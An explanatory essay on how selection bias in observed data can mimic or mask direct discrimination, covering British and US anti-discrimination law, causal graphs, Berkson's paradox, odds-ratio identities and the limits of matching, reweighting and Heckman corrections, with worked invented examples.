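# Telling direct discrimination apart from selection bias in observed data

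## Direct discrimination, causal graphs and selected data

Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, a trait such as sex or race for which such treatment is unlawful or many people consider it wrong. Selection bias is error caused by how people come to be in a dataset. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a firm's records show that it hired 20 per cent of the women who applied and 30 per cent of the men. A recruiter who marks women down could produce that gap, but so could one who ignores sex, if the women who applied differed from the men in some way that matters for the job and is missing from the records. Discrimination and selection bias can also occur together in the same firm.

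Lawyers and statisticians both ask what caused such a gap, but they use the word "direct" to mean different things.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in law

Under section 13 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, a person discriminates directly by treating someone "less favourably" than they treat or would treat others because of a protected characteristic. The words "would treat" allow a hypothetical comparison, so a woman rejected for a job does not have to find a man who got it. Section 13 lets an employer justify the treatment as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim only if the characteristic is age.

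Indirect discrimination, under section 19, involves a rule that applies to everyone. The rule must put people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage and put the claimant at that disadvantage, and the employer must be unable to show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. For example, a minimum height for recruits applies to every applicant but excludes more women than men.

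The rough American counterparts are disparate treatment and disparate impact, both covered in employment by Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Disparate treatment must be intentional, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), which held that firing someone merely for being gay or transgender is unlawful. Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a company required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs. The Court ruled that a practice that excludes Black workers is unlawful if the employer cannot show that it is related to job performance, even if the employer had no discriminatory purpose. Congress later added a version of this rule to the statute. The 1991 wording, which the Department of Justice quoted in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, requires an employer to show that such a practice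 is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".

Disparate impact is under political pressure in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they allow liability based on unequal effects alone. The opinion does not amend Title VII, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). By October the Commission had sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

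American courts commonly use the "but-for" test to decide whether an employer acted "because of" someone's sex. The test is met if the outcome would not have happened but for that person's sex. In his majority opinion in *Bostock*, Justice Neil Gorsuch described it as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several but-for causes. In his example, one driver runs a red light, another fails to signal a turn, and they collide; each failure is a but-for cause of the crash. An employer therefore cannot avoid liability by citing another reason for a dismissal, even a more important one, if sex was also a but-for cause.

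When we change a person's sex to test for discrimination, the result can depend on what else we hold fixed. Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, shows this with the facts of *Bostock*. Gerald Bostock was a man attracted to men. If we change his sex but keep his attraction to men, we compare him with a heterosexual woman, whom the county would presumably have kept on. If we change his sex but keep his sexual orientation, we compare him with a lesbian, whom it would presumably have fired. Sex is a but-for cause under the first comparison but not the second. The but-for test doesn't determine which comparison matters, and legal theorists disagree about what does, partly because they disagree about what makes discrimination wrong.

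### Causal graphs

A causal graph forces an analyst to say what changes and what stays fixed. It is a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects, drawn so that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Take a firm that recruits graduates, and give its variables letters:

- A is the protected attribute, here sex.
- Y is the outcome, here whether the firm hires the person.
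- M is the person's field of study, engineering or something else.
- C is whether the person has a family contact at the firm.
- U is skill, which the firm's records do not contain.

The arrow A → M represents the claim that sex affects what people study, and M → Y represents the claim that the firm prefers some fields to others. Together they make M a mediator, a variable through which the attribute affects the outcome. The arrow A → Y, the direct link, represents any effect of sex on hiring that does not run through another variable in the graph. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow because it rules out an effect.

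C is a common cause if it affects both field and hiring. For example, children of engineers may be more likely to study engineering and to know someone who can recommend them. In an invented example, half of all applicants have such a contact, and 80 per cent of those with a contact studied engineering, compared with 20 per cent of those without. The firm ignores field and hires 50 per cent of the applicants with a contact and 10 per cent of the others. The hiring rate is then 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 per cent, among engineers and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10, or 18 per cent, among everyone else. The records show a 24-point gap between the fields, although field has no effect on anyone's chances of being hired.

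Observing a value is different from setting it. P(Y = 1 | M = engineering) is the hiring rate among applicants who are engineers, 42 per cent. P(Y = 1 | do(M = engineering)) is the hiring rate if someone made every applicant an engineer and changed nothing else. Half the applicants would still have a contact, so the rate would be 30 per cent, the same as if everyone studied something else. An analyst who knows about the contacts can find that studying engineering has no effect on the hiring rate by comparing engineers with non-engineers within each contact group, where the rates are equal.

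A second notation describes the same idea person by person. Write Y(1) for the decision the firm would make about an applicant if that applicant were a woman, and Y(0) for its decision if the applicant were a man. The records contain only one of these two potential outcomes for each person. (What it would mean to set a person's sex is disputed; setting the sex stated on an application form is much simpler.) The average of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population is the total effect of sex on hiring, which Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, write as P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)). It includes every route from sex to hiring, including the one through field of study.

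The direct effect is the part that passes through none of the other variables in the model. To isolate it, an analyst has to hold the mediator fixed, and different ways of doing that can give different figures for the same recruiter. Suppose the recruiter's attitude lowers a woman's chance by 20 points in engineering and has no effect in other fields. The direct effect is −20 points if everyone's field is set to engineering, and zero if it is set to something else. Statisticians call these controlled direct effects. The natural direct effect, which Binkyte and her co-authors also define, changes sex but leaves each person in the field they would have chosen in the baseline condition. If the baseline is being a man, and 60 per cent of people would study engineering as men, the natural direct effect is −12 points.

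### Two meanings of "direct"

In a graph, then, whether an effect is "direct" depends on which variables are included, so the term can depart from its legal sense. With the minimum height rule, an analyst who records height will draw A → height → Y and find no direct link, while an analyst who lacks data on height will draw A → Y. The employer has done the same thing in both cases, and it is legally indirect discrimination because the employer applied one rule to everybody.

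Direct discrimination can also occur when the causal graph has no direct link from the protected characteristic to the decision. Suppose a recruiter rejects graduates of women's colleges in order to keep women out. If the data include the college, the whole effect of sex on the decision runs through that mediator. Yet sex is the recruiter's reason, which is what direct discrimination requires. The official notes to section 13 of the *Equality Act 2010* extend direct discrimination to people who are wrongly believed to have a characteristic, and to people who suffer because of their association with someone who has it. An employer who rejects an applicant in the false belief that he is Muslim directly discriminates against him, even though his actual religion may have had no effect on the decision.

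The legal notion of direct discrimination concerns why someone acted, while the graphical notion concerns which variables lie between a cause and an effect. The two often coincide, as when a recruiter reads "female" on a form and deducts points for it. But showing that discrimination is direct in one sense does not show that it is direct in the other. The evidence also differs. Binkyte and colleagues contrast the testimony, documents and expert opinion that a court uses to assign liability with the data and explicit assumptions that a computer scientist uses to estimate an effect.

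### Colliders and selected data

Colliders are the element of causal graphs that makes selection dangerous. A collider is a variable that two others both cause, such as Z in X → Z ← W. Unlike a mediator or a common cause, a collider does not by itself create an association between X and W. The association appears when an analyst looks only at cases in which Z has a particular value.

The statistician Joseph Berkson described the classic example in 1946. He considered researchers who look for a link between diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, by studying hospital patients. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents. One in ten has diabetes, one in ten has cholecystitis, and neither disease has anything to do with the other. The hospital admits everyone who has at least one of the two diseases, and it also admits a tenth of the remaining residents for other reasons, such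 as broken legs. The counts, invented for illustration, are these:

| Group | With cholecystitis | Without cholecystitis | Share with cholecystitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, diabetes | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Town, no diabetes | 900 | 8,100 | 10% |
| Hospital, diabetes | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Hospital, no diabetes | 900 | 810 | 53% |

Diabetes and cholecystitis are statistically independent in the town, but among hospital patients diabetes seems to protect against cholecystitis. Patients without diabetes must have been admitted for some other reason, and for about half of them that reason is cholecystitis. The pattern is not a counting error, and a larger hospital with the same admission rule would show it too.

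The strength of the distortion depends on the admission rule. If diabetes doubled a resident's chance of admission, cholecystitis tripled it, and having both multiplied it by exactly six, the two diseases would remain unrelated among admitted patients. We seldom have reason to expect real selection to follow this pattern.

The hiring example has the same structure once the graph includes a node for selection. Let S = 1 for everyone the analyst can see. The firm's records cover only applicants, so S = 1 means that the person applied. Suppose the firm runs a campaign that encourages women to apply whatever their experience, while men apply only when they are confident of their skill. Sex then affects who applies (A → S), and so does skill (U → S). Even if women and men are equally skilled in the population, the women who apply will be less skilled on average than the men who apply. Skill affects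 hiring (U → Y), so the firm will hire a smaller share of the women who apply, even if the recruiter never learns anyone's sex. The route A → S ← U → Y is a selection-induced path, a non-causal connection between attribute and outcome that opens because the analyst sees only cases with S = 1. The analyst need not have chosen this restriction, since the records already excluded people who did not apply.

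Legal arguments also depend on who is in the applicant pool. In October 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, where parents allege that a race-neutral admissions policy was deliberately meant to disadvantage Asian American children. According to Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, the suit originally failed because those children were not underrepresented compared with their share of the applicant pool. The justices will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that such a policy intentionally discriminates. If it must, the makeup of the pool will matter a great deal, and a comparison with applicants can mislead in either direction when who applies depends both on race and on something else that affects admission.

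### From a disparity to a discriminator

People who see a gap between groups often decide who or what is to blame through reasoning like the following. Few of them write out every step, but the conclusion depends on each one.

1. A and Y are associated in the data.
2. Y does not cause A, and nothing causes both.
3. So A causes Y.
4. With the mediators held fixed, what remains of the association is a direct effect.
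5. A direct effect on a decision is the decider treating people differently because of A.
6. So the decider discriminates.

Step 3 relies on a common rule of thumb: if two things are correlated, and not by chance, then one causes the other or something else causes both. Step 2 rules out all but one of these options. The rule holds for a whole population, but in selected data the selection itself can also produce a correlation, as in Berkson's hospital, so step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 has the same problem, because a path opened by selection can stay open while every mediator is held fixed. In the recruitment campaign, comparing women and men within the same field of study would not remove the difference in skill.

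Even with perfect data, step 5 would need its own defence, because it moves from the graphical sense of "direct" to the legal one. The move has serious advocates, including Plečko and Bareinboim (2022). In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, they start from one legal formulation of disparate treatment, on which a similarly situated person outside the protected class would have fared differently. They read this as a comparison that changes only the protected attribute, and conclude that the doctrine concerns direct discrimination in the causal sense. On that reading, the arrow A → Y already represents what the law forbids. The height rule is a difficulty for this view, because if height is left out of the data, the same arrow represents a rule that the employer applied to everyone alike.

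## How a direct link and a selection path produce the same data

A professional association asks everyone at a large firm whether they were promoted last year. Equal numbers of men (A = 0) and women (A = 1) reply, and 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women report a promotion (Y = 1). In this invented case, everyone answers truthfully, and there are too many replies for chance to explain the gap. The model contains no mediators, so any effect of sex on promotion is direct.

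The firm employs as many women as men, but some employees did not reply. Let s(a, y) be the chance that an employee with sex a and outcome y enters the data. For example, s(1, 0) is the chance that a woman replied if the firm had passed her over. The association does not know these chances, and what it can conclude about the firm depends on them.

### Four worlds, one dataset

The replies fit each of these four worlds exactly:

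| World | Promotion rate, all men | Promotion rate, all women | s(0,1) and s(1,0) | s(0,0) and s(1,1) | Effect of being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 | −20 points |
| (ii) | 50% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 | none |
| (iii) | 55% | 45% | 0.54 | 0.44 | −10 points |
| (iv) | 40% | 60% | 0.9 | 0.4 | +20 points |

In world (i), replying is random and the firm holds women back. In world (ii), the firm ignores sex, but promoted men like to report it and women who missed out want to complain, so these two groups reply more often. Of 1,000 men, 500 are promoted, and 300 of them reply, as do 200 of the 500 who missed out. Of 1,000 women, 500 are also promoted, and 200 of them reply, as do 300 of the 500 who missed out. The association therefore sees promotion rates of 60 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women, even though the firm treats everyone alike.

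World (iii) combines the two explanations. The firm disadvantages women, but the true gap is half the gap in the replies. In world (iv) the firm favours women. It promotes 400 of every 1,000 men, of whom 360 reply, and 240 of the other 600 men also reply, so 60 per cent of the men who reply were promoted, as before. It promotes 600 of every 1,000 women, of whom 240 reply, and 360 of the other 400 women also reply, so 40 per cent of the women who reply were promoted.

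We can't tell the worlds apart by the number of replies. With 1,000 employees of each sex, the table implies 1,000 replies in worlds (i) and (ii), 990 in (iii) and 1,200 in (iv). But we can multiply all four reply chances in a world by the same number without changing any percentage in the data. If the chances in world (iii) are 6/11 and 4/9, and those in world (iv) are 3/4 and 1/3, every world yields exactly 300 promoted men, 200 other men, 200 promoted women and 300 other women.

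The same method works for any promotion rates strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. Dividing each group's share of the replies by its share of the staff, then scaling the results so that none exceeds 1, gives chances of replying that fit the data. The replies alone therefore cannot rule out an effect of any size in either direction. Some effects require much stranger behaviour than others. If the firm promoted 10 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, promoted men would have to be 13.5 times as likely to reply as other men. That may be hard to believe, but the reason to doubt it comes from knowledge about surveys, not from the replies.

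People reply to this survey after the firm has made its decisions. Selection that happens before a decision can have the same result, as in the recruitment campaign that encouraged women to apply whatever their experience. Suppose 40 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women have the skill for a job, and a recruiter who never learns anyone's sex hires everyone with the skill and nobody else. Women apply with a chance of 0.6 whether or not they have it. Men apply with a chance of 0.9 if they have it and 0.4 if they don't. Out of 1,000 people of each sex, 360 skilled and 240 unskilled men apply, along with 240 skilled and 360 unskilled women. The recruiter hires 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. (For people who never applied, Y here means the decision the recruiter would have made.)

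### The odds-ratio identity

Bayes' rule shows how selection and the firm's behaviour combine. Among people of sex a who are in the data, the share with outcome y is

P(Y = y | A = a, S = 1) = s(a, y) × P(Y = y | A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a).

The odds of promotion are the chance of promotion divided by the chance of missing out. To get the odds in the data, divide this formula for y = 1 by the same formula for y = 0. The denominator P(S = 1 | A = a) cancels, which leaves

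odds in the data = odds in the population × s(a, 1) / s(a, 0).

Now divide the women's odds by the men's. The result, the odds ratio (OR), is 1 if the two groups do equally well and below 1 if women do worse:

OR in the data = OR in the population × s(1, 1) s(0, 0) / [s(1, 0) s(0, 1)].

*The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) proves this identity for an exposure and a disease, and describes it as well known. The paper calls the last factor the multiplicative interaction of exposure and outcome on selection. In the survey, this factor compares how much promotion multiplies a woman's chance of replying with how much it multiplies a man's.

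The odds of promotion in the replies are 2/3 for women and 3/2 for men, so the observed odds ratio is 4/9. Each world splits that number differently:

| World | OR in the population | Selection factor | OR in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | 4/9 | 1 | 4/9 |
| (ii) | 1 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| (iii) | 81/121 | 484/729 | 4/9 |
| (iv) | 9/4 | 16/81 | 4/9 |

The observed association of 4/9 is the product of two unknowns, the effect of sex on promotion and the selection factor. With ten times as many replies, we could estimate the association more precisely, but we still could not separate the two factors. The effect is therefore not identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely. Anyone who knew the selection factor could divide the association by it to recover the effect, and a defensible range for the factor would give a range for the effect.

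### When selection does no harm

The selection factor is 1 if entry to the data depends on sex alone. For example, if women are twice as likely as men to reply, but promotion doesn't change either sex's chance of replying, the promotion rate within each sex is the same among those who reply as among all staff.

The factor is also 1 if entry depends on the outcome alone, although the rates change. Suppose the true promotion rates are 60 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women, and promoted people of both sexes are twice as likely to reply as everyone else. The rates in the data rise to 75 and 57 per cent, but the odds ratio is still 4/9. Case-control studies in medicine rely on this. Researchers recruit most of the people who have a disease and only a few of those who don't, and they try to choose the healthy group without regard to exposure. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent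 Sampling* (Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding, 2011) shows that in a typical matched study, the odds ratio stays the same only if the analyst also conditions on the matching variables.

Even when entry into the data depends on both sex and outcome, the factor is 1 if their effects multiply. In the hospital example, one disease doubled the chance of admission, the other tripled it, and having both raised it exactly sixfold. Selection can therefore create a gap at a fair firm only if promotion changes women's chance of entering the data by a different ratio from men's. Showing that women reply more often, or that promoted people do, is not enough to explain the gap.

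A causal graph usually cannot establish that two effects multiply, because its arrows do not show effect sizes. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, derived an exact graphical condition for recovering the odds ratio from selected data. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) applies this kind of analysis to accident data and concludes that the causal odds ratio cannot be recovered when both exposure and outcome affect inclusion.

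Recovering the population rates is even harder. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved that selected data alone yield the population rate of Y given A only if the graph makes selection independent of Y given A. Part of their proof uses two models much like worlds (i) and (ii). In one model, the outcome is a fair coin flip, and cases enter the data with probability α if Y = 1 and β otherwise. In the other, selection does not depend on the outcome, but Y = 1 has probability α/(α + β). With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the true rates are 50 and 60 per cent, but the selected data show 60 per cent in both models, so no estimator can tell them apart, however large the sample.

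Rough knowledge of the selection process can still show the direction of the bias. Suppose being a woman and being promoted each raise the chance of replying, and together they raise it by no more than the sum of their separate effects. Jiang and Ding's results then imply that the true odds ratio is at least 4/9, so the replies exaggerate women's disadvantage or show one that doesn't exist. If women reply more often but promoted people reply less often, and the two effects add up, the replies understate the disadvantage. Neither result applies to worlds (ii) to (iv), where promotion makes men more likely to reply and women less likely.

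### Reichenbach's principle

Inferring causation from association can fail even for an attribute like sex, where it looks safest. In world (ii), sex is associated with promotion but has no effect on it. Promotion does not change anyone's sex, and nothing else in the model causes sex, so reverse causation and a common cause are both ruled out. Reichenbach's principle, the rule of thumb behind the inference, would then wrongly suggest that sex affects promotion.

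Sex is assigned more or less at random at conception, which removes common causes. But as Bareinboim and colleagues point out, randomisation does not remove selection bias, because whether people enter the data can still depend on what happened to them afterwards.

Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, prove a version of the principle that adds selection as a possible source of dependence, alone or combined with the others. They illustrate the need for it with records of COVID-19 patients in China and Italy in 2020, in which age and country were associated. An earlier analysis had drawn an arrow from country to age, which, taken literally, implies that moving people to another country would immediately change their ages. Selection is a more sensible explanation, because the records covered only people with a registered infection,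 and both age and country may affect the risk of infection.

Genetics offers a test in which researchers know the right answer in advance. Sons and daughters inherit autosomes, the chromosomes other than X and Y, by the same random process, so variants on them should be about equally common in both sexes. Pirastu, Cordioli, Nandakumar and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic analyses identify widespread sex-differential participation bias*, searched the genomes of about 3.3 million people for variants associated with being male or female. Sex appeared to be partly heritable through the autosomes. For instance, a variant of the FTO gene that raises body mass index was slightly more common in men than in women (odds ratio 1.02, p = 4.4 × 10⁻³⁶).

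They attributed the pattern to differences in who takes part in genetic studies. If they are right, the true odds ratio is 1, and the identity implies that the selection factor is 1.02. This distortion is far weaker than the survey's 4/9, but the enormous sample made the association look almost certain to be real. Pirastu said that with an ordinary disease in place of sex, "it would have looked perfectly legit", according to NSHG-PM's *Biobanks Beware*. Researchers who study hiring or promotion have no comparable way to know that the true effect is zero.

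In UK Biobank, a large British health database, participation rates differed between the sexes by only 1.3 percentage points. Lee and Han (2022) calculated in *A theory-based practical solution to correct for sex-differential participation bias* that a variant that affected men's and women's participation equally could not account for the observed pattern. It would have to affect one sex's participation more than the other's, which is the kind of interaction that the selection factor measures.

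Participation may not be the whole explanation. *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits* cites a later study that found no sex-specific genetic associations with taking part in UK Biobank, and another that traced many of the apparent associations to genotyping probes that had picked up the sex chromosomes by mistake. Ming and Harpak (2026), in *Drivers of systemic male-female allele frequency divergence in humans*, compared three databases to reduce such errors and still found twelve genes with differences between the sexes, though only three passed a stricter test that accounts for gene size. The explanations they consider are competition between sperm, deaths before birth, deaths after birth and study participation. All four are forms of selection in the causal sense, because each affects who is there to be sampled and none requires an autosomal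 variant to change anyone's sex.

### Drawing selection as a two-headed arrow

In causal graphs, the two-headed arrow A ↔ Y traditionally means that A and Y share an unmeasured cause. Judea Pearl, who did much to develop causal graphs, advised analysts to include such arrows between all pairs of variables by default, and to delete one only if both a common cause and selection bias are unlikely. Chen and his co-authors supplied the mathematics that justifies using the same arrow for selection.

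They work with structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and of independent background factors. In the survey, one background factor determines a person's sex, and another, which we can call luck, covers everything else that affects promotion. Their conditioning operation turns a model with a selection step into one without it:

1. Merge any background factors that become dependent among the selected cases.
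2. Replace the distribution of the background factors with their distribution among the selected cases.
3. Remove the selection variable.

In world (ii), sex and luck are independent among all staff, but the women who reply have had worse luck on average than the men who reply. The operation merges the two factors into one that affects both sex and promotion, drawn as A ↔ Y. The arrow means that sex and luck are associated among the people in the data, not that anything in the world causes both sex and promotion. The recruitment campaign gives the same arrow, because selection links sex to skill and skill affects hiring.

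Chen and colleagues imagine a car that starts only if its battery is charged and its starter works. Suppose, using invented figures, that one car in ten has a dead battery and, independently, one in ten has a broken starter. Of 100 cars, 81 start. Of the 19 that don't, 9 have only a dead battery, 9 have only a broken starter, and 1 has both. A mechanic sees only these 19. If she charges the battery in one of them, the car will start with probability 9/19, or 47 per cent, whereas 90 per cent of all cars would start with a charged battery. A model with a two-headed arrow between battery and starter gives the correct 47 per cent, even if she hasn't considered how cars come to her garage.

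If the firm may discriminate and selection may also be present, the graph has both A → Y and A ↔ Y. This is the standard example of a graph where the effect of A on Y is not identified, since the two-headed arrow can account for any part of the association. Shpitser and Pearl, in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012), give the general rule that an effect is identified unless the graph contains a hedge. Roughly, a hedge is two overlapping sets of variables, each connected by two-headed arrows and leading to the same outcome. Only one of the sets includes the variable we want to change. Here the sets are {A, Y} and {Y}, which form the smallest possible hedge.

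Analysts who study sex or race often leave out A ↔ Y because, they argue, nothing causes the attribute. This rules out a common cause but not selection. More sophisticated software does not remove the problem either. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (Chen and Mooij, 2026) presents an algorithm for analysts who do not know the graph and have only a summary of the graphs that fit. It returns a formula for the effect within the selected population if one formula is valid for all of those graphs, and reports failure if the effect is unidentifiable in at least one.

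### Changing a cause of selection

The two-headed arrow needs a caveat when an intervention changes a variable that affects selection, because the result depends on whether we select cars before imagining the change or after making it. The mechanic charges a battery after the car has failed to start, so her action cannot change which cars are in the garage. If someone instead charged every battery the night before, only cars with broken starters would fail to start, and none of them would start in the garage. But of the 19 cars that actually failed, 9 (47 per cent) would have started if their batteries had been charged the night before.

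After the conditioning operation, the model describes a fixed set of cases. Chen and colleagues therefore mark every variable that affects selection, directly or indirectly, as one that analysts should not intervene on in the usual sense. They also prove that, in general, no ordinary structural model can represent what happens when the change comes before selection.

Sex affects who replies to the survey, so the caveat applies. In world (ii), the people who replied would have fared the same had they been of the other sex, because the firm ignores sex. But if people decide whether to reply after learning their results, the replies would show 40 per cent if all staff were women and 60 per cent if all were men, because a different set of people would reply in each case.

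The observed gap is the correct answer to the second question in all four worlds, because nothing in the model causes sex. But someone who suspects the firm of discrimination wants to know how it treats a given set of employees, and that differs between the worlds. Among the people who replied, being a woman is a 20-point disadvantage in world (i) and has no effect in world (ii).

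## Why adjustment does not separate the two

Analysts usually adjust a raw gap by comparing men and women with the same grades, reweighting the records, or modeling how people entered the data. Each method can remove the distortion from selection if its assumptions hold. But those assumptions concern variables or people missing from the data, so analysts cannot use the data to confirm them.

### Comparing equally qualified applicants

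Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women could apply to a graduate programme, and half of each group is well qualified. The admissions committee ignores sex. It admits 80 per cent of well-qualified applicants and 20 per cent of the rest. Among men, 60 per cent of the well qualified apply and 30 per cent of the others. Among women the rates are the other way round, perhaps because rival universities recruit the best-qualified women early. The applicants then look like this:

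| Applicants | Number | Admitted | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-qualified men | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Other men | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| All men | 450 | 270 | 60% |
| Well-qualified women | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Other women | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| All women | 450 | 180 | 40% |

The 20-point gap comes entirely from the selection-induced path A → S ← U → Y, where U is qualifications. An analyst who has recorded U can block this path and remove the gap by comparing applicants with the same qualifications.

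Matching and regression both make this kind of comparison. Matching pairs each woman with a man who has the same recorded covariates. Regression predicts admission from sex and the covariates and treats the coefficient on sex as the effect. Both rely on ignorability, the assumption that, given the recorded covariates, the groups have the same distribution of potential outcomes. The assumption holds among all 2,000 people without any covariates, because men and women are equally qualified. It fails among applicants, because two-thirds of the men but only one-third of the women are well qualified. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) warns against assuming that ignorability in a population carries over to a selected part of it.

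Most admissions files have no column for U. Suppose this one has a test score instead, which is high for 80 per cent of well-qualified people and 20 per cent of the others, whatever their sex. Among high scorers, the committee admits 73 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women. Among low scorers, it admits 40 per cent of the men and 27 per cent of the women. Adjusting for the score therefore reduces the gap from 20 points to 13, and an analyst using regression would report those 13 points as the effect of sex. Adjusting for a covariate unrelated to qualifications or admission, such as month of birth, would leave the gap at 20 points.

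Adding S to the regression, as analysts sometimes propose, does not control for selection. S equals 1 for everyone in the file, so the regression cannot estimate its coefficient separately from the constant term. The analyst has also already conditioned on S = 1 by using the file, and that conditioning opened the path.

### When the outcome itself affects selection

Recording U solves the problem above because, once we know someone's sex and qualifications, the committee's decision is unrelated to whether that person applied. Now suppose all 2,000 people apply and the committee behaves as before, so it admits half of each sex. A student newspaper then surveys the applicants. Admitted men and rejected women reply with probability 0.6, and rejected men and admitted women reply with probability 0.4.

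The replies again show admission rates of 60 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women. This time the newspaper also asks about qualifications, and everyone answers accurately. Among well-qualified respondents, 86 per cent of the men and 73 per cent of the women got in. Among the others, 27 per cent of the men and 14 per cent of the women did. A 13-point gap remains at each level, although the committee still ignores sex and the newspaper has recorded everything the committee considered.

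Finer categories would not help. The odds-ratio identity also applies within each category, and because replying depends only on sex and outcome, the selection factor is 4/9 in every category. In the graph, an arrow now connects Y directly to S. No third variable can block a direct arrow, so no set of covariates guarantees a correct answer. Adjustment can also miss real discrimination. If a committee disadvantaged women but selection worked in their favour, the adjusted rates could be equal.

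Researchers who check predictive models for fairness have the same difficulty. They often compare a model's accuracy between groups, or test whether its errors are independent of group membership. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that both checks can fail on selected data. The best predictor that uses both group membership and the model's inputs remains correct for the full population if entry into the data depends on only one of these, but it may not if entry also depends on the outcome. Researchers can't detect the resulting errors in the selected data unless they know how the selection works.

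### Reweighting the same file

Analysts use inverse-probability weighting to approximate the full population from the people in the data. If someone had a one-in-three chance of entering the data, the analyst counts that person three times, once for themselves and twice for similar people who are missing. The method works when the chances are known, as when a survey designer samples one region at twice the rate of another.

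The admissions file contains 270 admitted men, 180 rejected men, 180 admitted women and 270 rejected women. If the committee is fair, the chance of applying depends on qualifications, so it differs between people the committee would admit and people it would reject. The committee would admit 500 of the 1,000 men, and 270 of them apply, a chance of 0.54. Of the 500 it would reject, 180 apply, a chance of 0.36. For women, the chance is 0.36 among those it would admit and 0.54 among those it would reject.

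In another world that fits the same file, everyone applies with a chance of 0.45, and the committee admits 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women because it prefers men. Dividing the counts by each world's chances gives these results:

| Group in the file | Count | Weighted for the fair committee | Weighted for the biased committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted men | 270 | 500 | 600 |
| Rejected men | 180 | 500 | 400 |
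| Admitted women | 180 | 500 | 400 |
| Rejected women | 270 | 500 | 600 |

We would conclude that the committee discriminates if we used the second set of weights, but not if we used the first. Both sets give totals of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, so we could not choose between them by checking the totals against a census. Weighting only by sex, so that the sample has the right share of women, leaves the rates at 60 and 40 per cent because everyone of the same sex gets the same weight.

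Bareinboim and colleagues point out that practitioners often cannot obtain the selection probabilities that weighting requires. Their example is the rate at which people with different salaries report what they earn. To estimate that rate, a researcher would have to know the salaries of people who do not report them.

### Selection models

The economist James Heckman published a different correction in 1979, for outcomes such as pay. Wages are visible only for people who work, and the unmeasured factors that lead someone to work may also affect what they can earn. His method has two steps:

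1. Estimate each person's chance of working, using variables recorded for workers and non-workers alike.
2. Add a correction term, calculated from that chance, to the regression that predicts wages.

The correction term is φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions, and Φ(z) is the person's estimated chance of working. For workers with the same estimated chance, the term equals the average of the unmeasured factors behind their decision to work. The term's coefficient measures how strongly those factors are associated with pay.

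Suppose 90 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women work, and working women earn £1 an hour less than working men. The correction term is 0.195 for men and 0.644 for women. If its coefficient is £2, selection has raised working women's average wage by £1.29 and working men's by £0.39, so the gap between what all men and all women could earn is £1.90. If the coefficient is −£2, the gap is £0.10.

When sex is the only variable in the first step, the correction term has one value for all men and another for all women, so the second step cannot separate the term's coefficient from the effect of sex. Researchers usually look for a variable that affects whether people work but not what they earn, such as the number of young children. Without such a variable, the estimate depends on the exact shape of the normal curve. The wage data cannot show whether children have no effect on pay, because that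 depends on how employers and families behave.

Bareinboim and colleagues attribute the success of Heckman's method to its assumptions of linearity and normality. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) similarly concludes that selection bias in a model of women's labour supply cannot be controlled without stronger assumptions about functional form.

Qiu and colleagues have since shown that such assumptions can be much weaker. They prove that selected data determine the average effect in the full population exactly when any two admissible models with different effects also produce different selected data. The analyst decides in advance which models are admissible by choosing which shapes of distribution and which kinds of selection to allow. For example, the effect can be determined when outcomes are normal, provided the covariates remove all confounding and everyone has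 at least some minimum chance of entering the data. Two normal curves with different means differ by an ever larger factor towards the tails, while selection with a minimum chance can distort the data only by a limited factor. The evidence that separates the two models is therefore strongest in the tails, where there are the fewest people.

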